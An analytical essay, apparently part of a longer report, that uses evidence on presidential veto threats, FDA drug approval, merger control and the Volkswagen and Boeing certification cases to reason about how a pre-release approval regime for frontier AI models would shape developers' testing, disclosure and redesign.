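Hassell and Kernell (2016) made such a comparison for 1985 to 2008 in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*. A rider is an unrelated policy or spending restriction that Congress attaches to an appropriations bill, one of the annual bills that fund the government. Because the government needs the money, a president who dislikes a rider is under pressure to accept it, so veto threats ought to be less likely to work against riders.

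The threats came from Statements of Administration Policy, in which the White House budget office tells Congress what the administration thinks of a bill. *Introduction to SAPs* (Kernell 2005) reports that the White House approves every such threat before it goes out, even one that says only that a cabinet secretary would recommend a veto. Officials explained that this is because every department would like to use the president's veto to protect its favourite policies.

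Hassell and Kernell compared 989 threatened and unthreatened riders. With other recorded differences held constant, a threat raised the estimated probability that a rider would be dropped before final passage from 18% to 58%. Congress would have dropped almost a third of the threatened riders that disappeared even without a threat, so the comparison group was needed to avoid overestimating the effect of threats.

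In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, Guenther and Kernell traced the history of all 186 threatened authorization bills, which set up or change government programmes, that passed both chambers between 1985 and 2016. Congress removed about half of the provisions that presidents had targeted, a far greater share than of comparable provisions that presidents had not targeted. Presidents signed 133 of the bills, or 72%, and Congress enacted eight more over a veto. The share signed is roughly in line with the other study's weighted estimate of 79% for threatened bills that reached the president between 1945 and 1992.

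Much of the effect on riders occurred in the Senate. Hassell and Kernell found that threats made little or no difference in the House, where the majority party largely controls what passes. In the Senate, a threat made a filibuster, in which a minority holds up a vote, 14% more likely. Threats also made the Senate 15% more likely to remove the rider and 19% more likely to deadlock and leave the bill to a conference committee, where the two chambers settle their differences. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* likewise found that the House was more likely to pass provisions that presidents disliked and the Senate was more likely to accommodate presidents.

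This suggests a mechanism missing from both basic models. The president's allies in the Senate could already obstruct a bill, and they learned from the veto threat which provisions were worth fighting. Congress may then have dropped a rider because a minority of senators made it too difficult to keep, even if the majority had learned nothing new about what the president would sign.

### The wording of a threat

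The threats in these two studies were unusually detailed. In *Veto Rhetoric*, Kernell describes them as counter-offers that each proposed changes that would let the president sign the bill. Defiant threats, such as Ronald Reagan's invitation to Congress to "make my day" by raising taxes, don't appear in these documents. The estimate that Congress removes about half of the targeted provisions may therefore not apply when Congress has to guess what would satisfy the president.

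The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) reports that, excluding appropriations bills, half of Bush's written threats and 92% of Obama's were aimed at whole bills rather than particular provisions. An objection to a whole bill can still come with a proposed alternative, but the figures make it doubtful that every threat offered Congress a clear way to avoid a veto.

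The same analysis separates threats in which the president himself says he will veto a bill from weaker ones in which his senior advisers say they would recommend a veto. When a bill reached the president after a threat in his own name, he vetoed it 70.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% after a threat from his advisers. The weaker wording leaves room to compromise, and both presidents used it for more than 90% of their objections to part of a bill.

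Threats in the president's own name thus look more like the pledges in the commitment model than veto threats in general do. But the 70.6% figure comes from only 17 cases, and the wording may not have caused the vetoes, since a president may reserve his firmest language for bills he already expects to veto. The firmer threats also did not stop more bills. About 75% of them concerned bills that never reached the president, compared with 87% of the advisers' threats.

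### A less favourable count

In *The Bait and Switch*, Jarvis (2016) examined 54 bills that Bill Clinton threatened to veto, leaving out those that died for unrelated reasons. Congress passed 22 of them (41%) without substantial change, and Clinton vetoed them. Congress gave in completely on 16, sometimes by dropping the bill. For another 12, it reached a compromise that Clinton signed. Two more compromises ended in vetoes, and Clinton backed down on the remaining two.

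On this evidence, Congress initially conceded something in 30 of the 54 cases, well below the rate that Cameron and colleagues' weights imply. Congress returned to the issue after 10 of Clinton's 24 vetoes, compromising in eight cases and meeting all his demands in two. Counting those later rounds, Congress gave way at least partly in 38 of the 54 disputes. After the other 14 vetoes it passed no similar bill, so the threat and the veto blocked the legislation without getting it redesigned.

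The way researchers find threats probably explains some of the difference. Jarvis relied mainly on *The New York Times*, and newspapers favour open conflict. Kernell found that in the Congress of 1991–92, formal statements were the only record of a threat for 37 bills, 19% of all those threatened. Threats that attract wide attention also seem to end badly more often. *Presidents’ Vetoes and Audience Costs* traced 20 bills about which pollsters had asked whether the president should carry out his threat. Presidents vetoed ten, seven died in Congress and three became law.

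Formal statements are also an incomplete record of veto threats. They covered only about 72% of the threatened bills that Kernell identified for 1991–92. Clinton made no threats in them during his first two years, although he publicly vowed to veto any health insurance bill that did not cover everyone. Some provisions that the studies counted as unthreatened may therefore have been threatened outside a formal statement. If so, the studies understate the effect of threats.

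Jarvis also found that a threat's effect depends on whether the president has carried out earlier ones. After Dwight Eisenhower failed to carry out a threat in 1958, Congress revived proposals that his threats had killed. He had to veto several bills to restore his credibility.

### Why the size of the effect remains uncertain

Presidents choose which provisions to threaten, and that choice could bias the estimates in either direction. White House officials told Kernell that a threat may lose credibility with overuse. If presidents save threats for fights they can win, the targeted provisions were already weak and the studies overstate the threats' effect. If presidents instead threaten the provisions that the opposing party is most determined to keep, the studies understate it. Statistical controls adjust only for recorded differences, and there is no exact record of how strongly a majority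 wants a rider.

Bills that never pass also make the effect of threats hard to measure. Cameron and colleagues excluded them, and noted that threats may reduce a bill's chance of passing, which their data could not measure. In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, 658 of the 844 threatened authorization bills (78%) never reached the president, but 58% of unthreatened bills that passed one chamber also failed. The 20-point gap does not isolate the effect of threats, because presidents tend to threaten contentious bills that might have failed anyway.

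The missing bills also affect the finding about provisions, which covers only bills that both chambers eventually passed. Congress may have been most willing to compromise on these. When Congress refused to remove a provision, the whole bill may have died and been left out of the calculation. That would be a success for a president who only wanted to stop the bill, but not for one who wanted a better law. The Congressional Research Service says it did not track whether the contents of dead bills later passed in other legislation.

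Even for bills that passed, coders could see that Congress had made a concession but not how much it mattered. The category "some concessions" covers both a bill that met one trivial objection out of ten and a bill that met nine serious ones. Counting provisions is more precise, but it still gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major spending restriction. A committee might also insert a provision it doesn't much want, expecting to trade it away. Removing it would then look like a victory for the president, even though the final bill was no better for the president than what the committee would have accepted from the start.

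All these studies estimate what a threat adds when the president already has a veto. They leave out what Congress never proposes because it expects a refusal. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron explains that this larger effect remains an open question because there are no presidents without a veto to compare with. He still considers threats remarkably effective at extracting concessions. Independent checks on the provision-level estimates would be useful, since Kernell co-wrote both main studies. Kernell's *Veto rhetoric* (2024) continues the same line of research in a chapter on legislative impact written with Guenther and Hassell.

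### From bills to AI models

Partial concessions are likely to be common in AI releases too, because a developer, like Congress, benefits from conceding only as much as it must. If a regulator threatens to block a release, gets half of what it asked for and then allows the release, this alone doesn't show that the regulator was bluffing or that the developer defeated it.

The comparison of threatened and unthreatened provisions could also be adapted to AI. Suppose a reviewer reports ten weaknesses in a model and threatens to block its release unless the developer fixes four of them. If the developer fixes only those four, the threat probably mattered. If it fixes all ten, the threat may have added little. This comparison requires objections specific enough to track one by one, unlike a general demand for "stronger safeguards". *Preemptive Action*, which uses presidents' statements to score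 early presidential opposition to foreign-policy bills, notes that the statements often address individual sections.

The comparison would be less reliable for AI than for Congress. Opposition majorities often wanted the riders that drew veto threats, whereas a developer has its own reasons to remove a flaw that helps attackers. A reviewer would probably attach its threat to the most dangerous weaknesses, which the developer was already most likely to fix. Comparing how often threatened and unthreatened weaknesses were fixed would then exaggerate the effect of the threat.

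A concession is also harder to verify in an AI model than in a bill, because a model's properties have to be discovered through testing. Cameron's coders reached 91% agreement because they were comparing written objections with written changes. Two evaluators of a revised model would first have to agree on which tests to run, and both might still miss the same flaw.

The Senate's role may not carry over to AI companies either. Senators can obstruct a bill without the majority's permission, while a company's safety staff have only the powers the company gives them.

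Finally, news reports on AI cases would probably include too many confrontations and too few quiet concessions, as they do for veto threats.

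## Drug approval and merger control as evidence of design under review

A president threatens to veto bills one at a time, but drug regulators and merger authorities have a standing power to refuse approval. Companies plan around that power long before they file, so much of its effect is on products and deals that they never submit for review.

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so an unapproved drug stays off the market, as a blocked AI model would. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) draws on reliable development records for 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people. Companies submitted 2,789 of these (16.7%) to the FDA, and had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. They would have dropped many of those drugs under any regulator, since most failed drugs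 fail because they don't work. The figure measures how much sorting happens before an application, but not how much of it the FDA causes.

### When a company applies and when it gives up

Carpenter and Ting model this sorting as a game between a regulator and a firm with one product:

1. The firm learns privately whether its product is weak or strong. The regulator knows only how common each type is.
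2. The firm applies for approval, withdraws, or pays for a test whose result everybody can see.
3. After one test it has the same three choices. After two it must apply or withdraw.
4. If the firm applies, the regulator approves or refuses, and the game ends.

If the regulator approves a product, the firm earns an amount equal to the product's quality. The firm pays for each test and for applying. The regulator gains from an approval only if the product's quality is above a minimum standard.

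Some illustrative numbers show how the game works. Let quality be the chance that a test succeeds, and suppose that what the firm already knows is worth ten earlier tests, with two successes for a weak product and three for a strong one. The regulator's minimum is 0.32. Each new test changes the expected quality as follows:

| Test results so far | Weak product | Strong product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
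| One success | 3/11 = 0.27 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| One success and one failure | 3/12 = 0.25 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Two successes | 4/12 = 0.33 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

Neither product meets the regulator's standard at the start. A strong product needs one success to meet it, even if it also has a failure, while a weak one needs two successes. In this model, the firm tests only because the regulator can refuse approval. Without a regulator, it would sell either product immediately, without testing it, because any product earns something and tests cost money.

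Now suppose that 30% of products are strong, a test costs 0.003 and an application costs 0.1. Among products that have passed one test, the average quality is 0.31, just below the minimum, so the regulator cannot approve them all. If only firms with strong products applied, the regulator would approve every application, and firms with weak products would then apply too. In equilibrium, firms with strong products always apply after one success, while firms with weak products apply 59% of the time and otherwise pay for a second test. The regulator refuses 41% of applications made after one success, which leaves a firm with a weak product indifferent between applying and testing again.

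After a failed first test, the firm always retests a strong product but abandons a weak one 89% of the time. In total, 49% of strong products and 16% of weak ones reach the regulator. The regulator's power to refuse approval keeps most weak products away, but the rest are hard to detect. Weak products make up 48% of early applications, whose average quality is exactly 0.32. Carpenter and Ting say the regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard.

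The regulator therefore makes both kinds of error. In the example, it approves a weak product in 28% of early applications and refuses a strong one in 21%. The same numbers also allow a second equilibrium, in which no firm applies after only one test. In that equilibrium, strong products that have already passed a test, which make up 9% of all products, reach the market later than the regulator would like.

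A firm's size matters because large, experienced firms can usually test more cheaply. When testing is cheap, a firm with a weak product is more willing to test again instead of applying early and hoping for approval. The regulator can then refuse fewer early applications, so it approves more weak products from large firms. After a long development, the prediction reverses. A small firm that paid for another test after a failure was probably confident in its product, whereas a large firm's decision to keep testing is weaker evidence of confidence. The regulator therefore trusts the small firm more and approves more of its weak products. In both cases, the firms that get more weak products approved also have fewer good products wrongly refused.

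A burdensome filing process can make a regulator too trusting of the applicants who complete it. If the application cost rises from 0.1 to 0.15, willingness to apply becomes a stronger signal of quality, and the regulator refuses 28% of early applications instead of 41%. But the share that ends with the approval of a weak product rises from 28% to 35%.

Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about bad approvals on two sets of drugs. For 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985, they measured the length of later safety revisions to the label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether each later left the market in another highly developed country, or never entered at least five such markets. In both sets, among larger firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer problems, as the model predicts. In the newer set, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience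 was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in foreign withdrawals. A fall that large would nearly eliminate withdrawals in that group, so the direction is more believable than the size. The evidence for the opposite pattern after short development is thin because the only statistically significant estimate comes from 18 drugs.

The model also leaves out design, since a product's quality is fixed and the firm only learns about it and decides whether to continue. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) does include effort, in a model where a government agency works on a new regulation and an overseer can veto it but sees only some of the work. The veto can improve the regulation, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer sees and too little into the rest. An AI developer facing a similar reviewer might put a lot of effort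 into documented evaluations and neglect training work that outsiders can't check.

### Changes to the drug, the trial and the application

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it usually sends the company a letter listing deficiencies, which the company can correct before applying again. An eventual approval's value as evidence of safety depends on what the company changed after the refusal.

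| What the company changes | Typical objection | What a later approval suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | A manufacturing fault, or the wrong dose | Patients may get a better product |
| The trial | The trial measured something that matters little to patients | The evidence is better, but the drug may be the same |
| The application | The label is inaccurate, or the file is incomplete | Doctors or reviewers have better information about the same drug |

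*D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review of one psychiatric drug's development, quotes figures from a large study of unsuccessful first-time FDA applications. The right dose was uncertain in 15.9% of them. In 13.2%, the measured outcomes did not adequately reflect a meaningful benefit to patients. Results were inconsistent between outcome measures in 13.2% and between trial sites in 11.3%, and the drug worked poorly compared with the standard treatment in 13.2%. A company can answer several of these objections with a better trial of the same molecule, but it cannot honestly do so if the drug is worse than the existing treatment.

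By contrast, objections to HIV drugs that companies wanted to register for poorer countries were mostly about how the drugs were made and labelled. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* counted 260 applications, of which 95 received at least one refusal letter and one received six. Manufacturing and chemistry made up 44% of the reasons for refusal, labelling 23% and facility inspections 20%. Many of the applications were for generic versions of drugs that regulators already knew, so there was less to dispute about whether they worked. But a manufacturing fault can still harm patients, so correcting one improves the product even though the molecule stays the same.

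*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that the agency refused to accept 73 of 1,180 new drug applications (6.2%) for full review, for reasons that companies seldom disclosed. Completing a refused application may require new data or only better paperwork, so a count of later approvals would not show how often the evidence had improved.

A count of official refusals also leaves out many of the regulator's objections. Health Canada considered 272 new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022, approving 257 and formally rejecting only two, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. In 11 other cases, the company withdrew after Health Canada had found deficiencies that would have ruled out approval. Someone counting only formal rejections would attribute those withdrawals to the companies' own choice.

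Bargaining can begin even before a trial does. Under a procedure called special protocol assessment, a company can ask the FDA to agree to the design of certain trials in advance. The prospect of refusal then affects how the company will measure the drug's effects, while the plan is still easy to change. An AI developer and a reviewer could similarly agree beforehand on which tests a model must pass. This would not in itself make the model safer, but it would make it harder for the reviewer to demand more later and for the developer to choose the most flattering test after seeing the results.

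### Deadlines and duties after approval

A 1992 US law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker later studied how the deadlines affected the agency's decisions. Harvard News Office (2008) reported that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, and that the study linked these approvals to later safety withdrawals, manufacturing revisions and label changes. The journal afterwards published a correction, so the original announcement should not be taken as the final result.

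The finding and the earlier result from Carpenter and Ting could both hold, even though the earlier paper linked shorter expected approval times to fewer bad approvals. Faster review on average is different from a rush in the last weeks. More staff can speed up every review, while a deadline can push a reviewer to decide a difficult case before it is ready. The earlier result is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant for only one of the two measures of error, and Carpenter and Ting note that better technology for detecting hazards could explain it.

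Deadlines in AI bills could have a stronger effect than the FDA's target dates. A drug still needs approval if the FDA misses its date, but under the American AI Security Act, a missed deadline would let the developer deploy. The reviewer would have a reason to refuse a difficult model just before the deadline, and the developer would have a reason to submit its most complicated evidence late.

After approval the regulator has less leverage. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* followed 137 studies in children that the FDA required when it approved 62 drugs between 2015 and 2019. Companies delayed 65 of the studies (47%). Lost leverage may not explain all the delays, because trials in children are hard to run and there was no comparison group. Still, a reviewer that allows an AI release on the condition that tests follow should expect some of those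 tests to be late, unless it can also restrict the model in the meantime.

### Mergers that companies abandon, alter or hide

Merger control offers better evidence on redesign because companies can change a deal to meet an objection. For example, they may sell one of two competing businesses or leave part of the target out of the purchase. An authority can prohibit a merger or accept such changes, which competition lawyers call remedies.

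Most evidence on what happens before a merger filing comes from surveys, which the UK government's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* (2017) reviews. In 2007 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 234 senior competition lawyers and 202 companies for the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then one of the UK's competition authorities. The lawyers' answers implied that for every merger the authorities blocked or modified, companies had abandoned or modified at least five others on competition grounds before the OFT knew of them. The companies said they had taken outside legal advice in only a quarter of such decisions, so counting the decisions made without it would raise the ratio to about 20 to one.

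Across four surveys in Britain and the Netherlands, companies abandoned between 4% and 18% of potential mergers because they expected trouble from the authorities, and altered between 2% and 15%. The highest figures come from a survey that covered only 33 mergers. One of the Dutch surveys also recorded other reasons for abandoning mergers, and found that companies dropped 58% of the plans they discussed because the deal was not attractive enough and only 5% because of merger control. Without data on those other reasons, a researcher could easily have attributed unrelated decisions to merger control.

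The reliability of these numbers is disputed. VoxEU treats the five-to-one ratio as a lower bound because it misses decisions that companies made without lawyers. Veljanovski (2014), in *A Statistical Analysis of U.K. Antitrust Enforcement*, calls the survey evidence for the OFT's deterrent effect flawed and not credible. Even the UK government warns that the estimates are old, imprecise and based on what people said rather than what they did. Lawyers who are asked why a client gave up a deal may well overrate the effect of their own advice.

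Even with accurate answers, the ratio would be a poor guide, for the same reason that a count of vetoes does not measure veto power. As Centre for Competition Policy (2017) points out, a perfect merger authority would have no harmful deals left to block. To learn what one more refusal achieves, researchers have to compare periods or countries where authorities blocked more or fewer deals.

Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros (2009), in *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow*, made that comparison with data from several countries, controlling for earlier merger activity. The UK government's review reports their estimate that 10% more prohibitions led to 1.3% to 1.84% fewer merger proposals. Negotiated settlements did not reduce proposals, which rose slightly after them. Later studies of European mergers disagree about which measures deter. One found a deterrent effect only for remedies agreed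 in the first phase of review, while another found it for prohibitions and second-phase remedies.

A fall in merger proposals could mean fewer harmful deals or just fewer deals overall. Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts argue in *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy* that the number of proposals is a better indicator of a change in policy than their content, because a policy change can affect content in either direction. If an authority becomes more willing to settle, a company risks less by proposing a harmful deal, but it may also make the deal milder in the hope of a settlement instead of a prohibition. The cross-country estimates therefore provide little evidence about redesign, and the surveys, though less reliable, are still the best source on it.

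Settlements can make the first proposal worse. In a model by Salop that the UK government's review describes, an authority accepts a weak settlement because it fears that a court will wrongly clear a harmful merger. Companies foresee this and propose a more harmful deal than they otherwise would. An AI developer might likewise submit a model with looser safeguards than it plans to use at release, then offer the planned safeguards as a concession. A reviewer could guard against this by asking for dated internal plans, or by refusing the first version outright often enough to make the tactic risky.

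Merger review also deters good deals. *Deterrence in Merger Review* models companies that don't know what the agency or a court will do and must decide at each stage whether to continue. It concludes that recent US policy changes are likely to deter bad mergers but even more good ones. If AI review is similarly costly and unpredictable, a small developer with a harmless model may give up before a large one with a dangerous model does.

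Other companies carry out their plan in a way that avoids the authority's review. US law requires advance notice only of mergers above a certain size, so a buyer can make several small purchases that nobody reviews. Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is ‘too permissive’* also mentions "acquihires", in which a company takes on a rival's staff instead of buying the business. Such deals look the same in the authority's statistics as deals that companies gave up, and the difference shows only in what happens to competition in the market afterwards.

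AI developers could avoid review in similar ways. They could present a new model as an update to an approved one, train it just below the size at which review begins, or use it only inside the company. A fall in the number of models submitted for review would therefore be weak evidence that developers had stopped building dangerous ones.

### An FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed an approval system for AI modelled on the FDA's. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites earlier work on the idea by Carpenter and Ezell, argues that governments should seriously consider one for frontier models, but does not recommend starting at once. It treats three of its recommendations as urgent for anyone who wants such a system within a few years, and says governments should seriously pursue four more before applying the system to frontier models.

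*Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A device that looks for tumours in scans has one purpose, and a trial can measure how many tumours it misses. But people use a general-purpose model to write software, answer medical questions and do many other things, so no single measurement can show whether it is safe. The reviewer has to choose which dangers to test and how much of each to tolerate. This resembles merger control more than drug approval, since a merger authority must also judge future harm without a trial to rely on.

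A company whose drug fails its trials can change the dose or look for another use, but if it alters the molecule, it has a new drug to test. The FDA's power therefore works largely by selection, keeping weak drugs off the market. An AI developer can retrain a model or add a classifier and resubmit within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Because redesigns and narrow fixes are both much easier for AI models than for drugs, a similar power over AI should lead to more of each than the drug evidence suggests.

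That flexibility causes problems after approval, because developers change their models and safeguards all the time, while an approved drug stays the same for years. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs along with risky new features. But if updates needed no approval, a developer could win approval with strict safeguards and loosen them a month later. The reviewer could exempt changes that only tighten safeguards, but someone would still have to check that they do, since a classifier adjusted to catch one kind of attack may miss another.

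In Carpenter and Ting's model, applying for approval screens out weak products only because it is expensive compared with what an approval is worth. For a developer that has spent heavily on a flagship AI model, more tests and a long application cost little compared with expected sales, so its willingness to go through them is weak evidence of the AI model's safety. Carpenter and Ting also assume that the regulator sees every test result, but an AI developer can run tests privately first and decide which ones to show.

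Drug companies can learn what the FDA will accept from thousands of past decisions. A new AI regulator would build up such a record slowly, because only a few companies build frontier models and each releases a handful a year. Those companies would have to guess at the regulator's standard for some time, and its first refusals would influence their plans far more than any single FDA decision influences a drug company's.

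## How the prospect of refusal changes testing

Unlike the drug companies in Carpenter and Ting's model, an AI developer can keep test results to itself. It also decides which version of the model to test, which tests to run, how hard to search for failures and when to stop. Any of these decisions can improve the reported result without making the model safer. For example, a model on its default settings may fail a dangerous task that it could complete with better tools or more computing time, or with its refusals removed. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out such abilities, and a developer that does little of it will probably underestimate what its model can do.

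The prospect of refusal gives a developer a reason to collect evidence that would persuade the reviewer, but also a reason not to look for evidence against the model, or not to show it. Which reason is stronger depends on what tests cost, how much evidence the reviewer demands and how much of the testing the reviewer can see.

### How a higher bar affects the amount of evidence

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and a reviewer that decides on approval. Neither knows at first whether the product is good, and both see every result. The firm earns the same from approval whether or not the product is good, so it values evidence only for persuading the reviewer. It keeps testing until the evidence is good enough for approval or so poor that more tests aren't worth their cost.

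Raising the bar for approval also makes the developer give up sooner, because approval now requires a larger lead of passes over failures. In an example with invented numbers, half of all AI models are safe. A safe model passes each test with probability 2/3 and an unsafe one with probability 1/3, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe and each failure halves them. Each test costs the developer 5% of what approval is worth. The reviewer approves a model once its passes outnumber its failures by a fixed margin, which is the bar.

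| Bar | Developer gives up when failures lead by | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 93% | 47% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 77% | 10% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 52% | 3% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 51% | 2% | 4.4 |
| 6 | It never starts | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Raising the reviewer's bar produces more evidence until the bar reaches 3. At a bar of 4, a developer whose first test fails abandons the model, so the average number of tests drops and almost half of the safe models never reach the market. At a bar of 6, developers don't test at all. If approving an unsafe model does twice as much harm as approving a safe one does good, the reviewer's best choice is a bar of 3.

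The reviewer may not be able to keep to that choice. Once a developer has reached 3, the reviewer would gain by asking for another test, since the developer pays for it and is too close to approval to give up. A developer that expected the demands to rise to 6 would never have started. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the reviewer and the firm gain if the reviewer commits in advance to a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on. If the developer could make a single take-it-or-leave-it application, it would stop testing at 1, where the reviewer only just prefers approval to refusal.

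The cost of tests matters as much as the bar. If each test cost only 1% of what approval is worth, a developer facing a bar of 4 would give up only when failures outnumbered passes by 4. It would run 10.6 tests on average, and the reviewer would approve 94% of safe models and 6% of unsafe ones. A company with a flagship AI model is probably closer to this case, although it may lose more money from weeks of delay than it spends on the tests.

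A reviewer can also lower the bar after poor results to keep the firm testing. Henry and Ottaviani describe a 2017 paper by McClellan in which this is the best policy for a reviewer that can commit to it. Outsiders who saw an AI regulator do the same would probably call it a retreat. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) simulated antibiotic approval rules that account for the firm's incentives at each stage. These rules raised the estimated benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard rules that fix the whole experiment in advance.

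Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome is the same whether testing is public or the firm sees the results privately, provided that the firm can prove whatever it discloses and the reviewer knows how long the research lasted. If a developer tested for six weeks but handed over two weeks of results, the reviewer would then know that some were missing. A reviewer that doesn't know how much testing took place can't detect omissions this way.

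### Reporting only the pass

Suppose an unsafe version of a model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test. A developer tests five unsafe versions independently and reports only a passing result. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The reported result is genuine, but the reviewer will think the chance of a false pass was 10%.

Versions of one model often share weaknesses, so their results may not be independent, and the real chance of a false pass would then lie between 10% and 41%. But a developer can make more than five attempts, and with 22 independent ones, the chance is above 90%.

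The hidden attempts also make a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose half of all developers have safe models, and a safe version passes the test 90% of the time while an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. If each developer has one attempt, a model that passes has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If each developer secretly had five attempts, that chance is 29%.

Several arrangements would reduce the problem:

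| Arrangement | Chance that an unsafe version gets through |
|---|---|
| Five private tests, with only a pass reported | 41% |
| One version and one test, registered in advance | 10% |
| All five results disclosed, using a harder test that an unsafe version passes 2.1% of the time | 10% |
| Five private tests, then one fresh test by the reviewer on a version that passed | 4% |
| Up to five fresh tests by the reviewer, with a new version after each failure | 41% |

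Advance registration works only if the developer can't register several versions and drop the failures. If the developer had to disclose every result, the reviewer would see four failures beside the pass. That pattern is 729 times as likely to come from five unsafe versions as from five safe ones, so the reviewer would hardly need a harder test. Having the reviewer run the test gives the best protection in this example, but not if the developer can keep resubmitting. A regulator that blocks a model and then tests each replacement therefore has to count the retests.

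Expected profit determines how many developers apply for approval. If approval is worth 100 times the cost of a test, a 10% chance of a false pass is worth ten times the cost of the test, so even a developer that knows its model is unsafe will apply. Applying would be unprofitable for that developer if unsafe models passed less than 1% of the time. A stricter test can therefore reduce applications for unsafe models as well as approvals of them, although an earlier example shows that it can drive away safe models too. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator that ignores the profit motive risks being exploited. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how the approval threshold affects both a firm's decision to apply and what it reports, and checks the results against drug approvals.

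Selected results don't always leave the reviewer worse informed. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare a random result with the best of several, for a reviewer that knows it is seeing the best and allows for it. The answer depends on how luck affects the scores. Say that safe models score two points higher than unsafe ones on average, and that the reviewer sets its pass mark so that 10% of unsafe models get through:

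- If luck follows a normal bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a reviewer that sees one random score wrongly refuses 24% of safe models. A reviewer that sees the best of five wrongly refuses only 4%. Very lucky scores are rare, so the best scores lie close together and the two kinds of model are easier to tell apart.
- If luck follows an exponential distribution with the same spread, large flukes are more common and the best score is more often one of them. Seeing the best of five then raises wrongful refusals from 26% to 43%.

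The benefit in the bell-curve case depends on the reviewer raising its pass mark from 1.3 to 2.0 points above the average unsafe model. A reviewer that didn't know about the other four scores would leave the mark at 1.3, and 41% of unsafe models would pass. Real reviewers may not adjust as well as the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment based on an earlier version of this model, found that people in the researcher's role selected their results much as predicted and always benefited from being able to select them, but people in the evaluator's role departed significantly from the predictions.

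### Cheating a test and controlling the evidence

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because the company had written software to recognise the tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected a laboratory test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the discrepancy, which university researchers found in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road.

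The prospect of refusal contributed both to Volkswagen's cheating and to its later admission. The company could not legally sell the cars without certification, which gave it a motive to cheat, though it also wanted to save the cost of cleaner engines. After the road tests, it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, which California's regulator retested and found to be of limited benefit. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after the regulators made clear that they would not certify the next year's diesels without an adequate explanation.

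Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator can go wrong by depending on the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that Boeing had changed the software so it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it gave the FAA still listed the original limit of 0.6 degrees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

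Deception was part of the Boeing case too. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need, although a jury acquitted one of them in 2022. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training, so its reason to say little was the prospect of a stricter training rule more than the prospect of a refused aircraft. But delegation would have been risky even with an honest applicant. If Boeing's engineers misjudged how pilots would react, nobody independent was likely to notice, because the regulator relied on the same engineers.

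Unannounced tests under realistic conditions are a good defence against developers who, like Volkswagen, design a product to behave differently when it is being tested. A regulator that relies on the applicant's own testing, as the FAA does, needs its own experts and access to the applicant's raw data. Outside reviewers of AI models often have little of either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found no mention of an independent review of dangerous-capability evaluations at any of the nine AI companies it covered. Several companies let outsiders run their own tests but control what is published. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testers need its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it has the final say on what goes into a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Google DeepMind gave a similar answer. METR, an independent evaluator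 that published its findings, said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

### Less time to test

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By April 2025, it was giving testers only days with its o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relied on a Financial Times report. People involved said testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had also run some of its most demanding tests for biological misuse only on older, less capable models, and had tested intermediate versions instead of the final ones. The company replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the released models.

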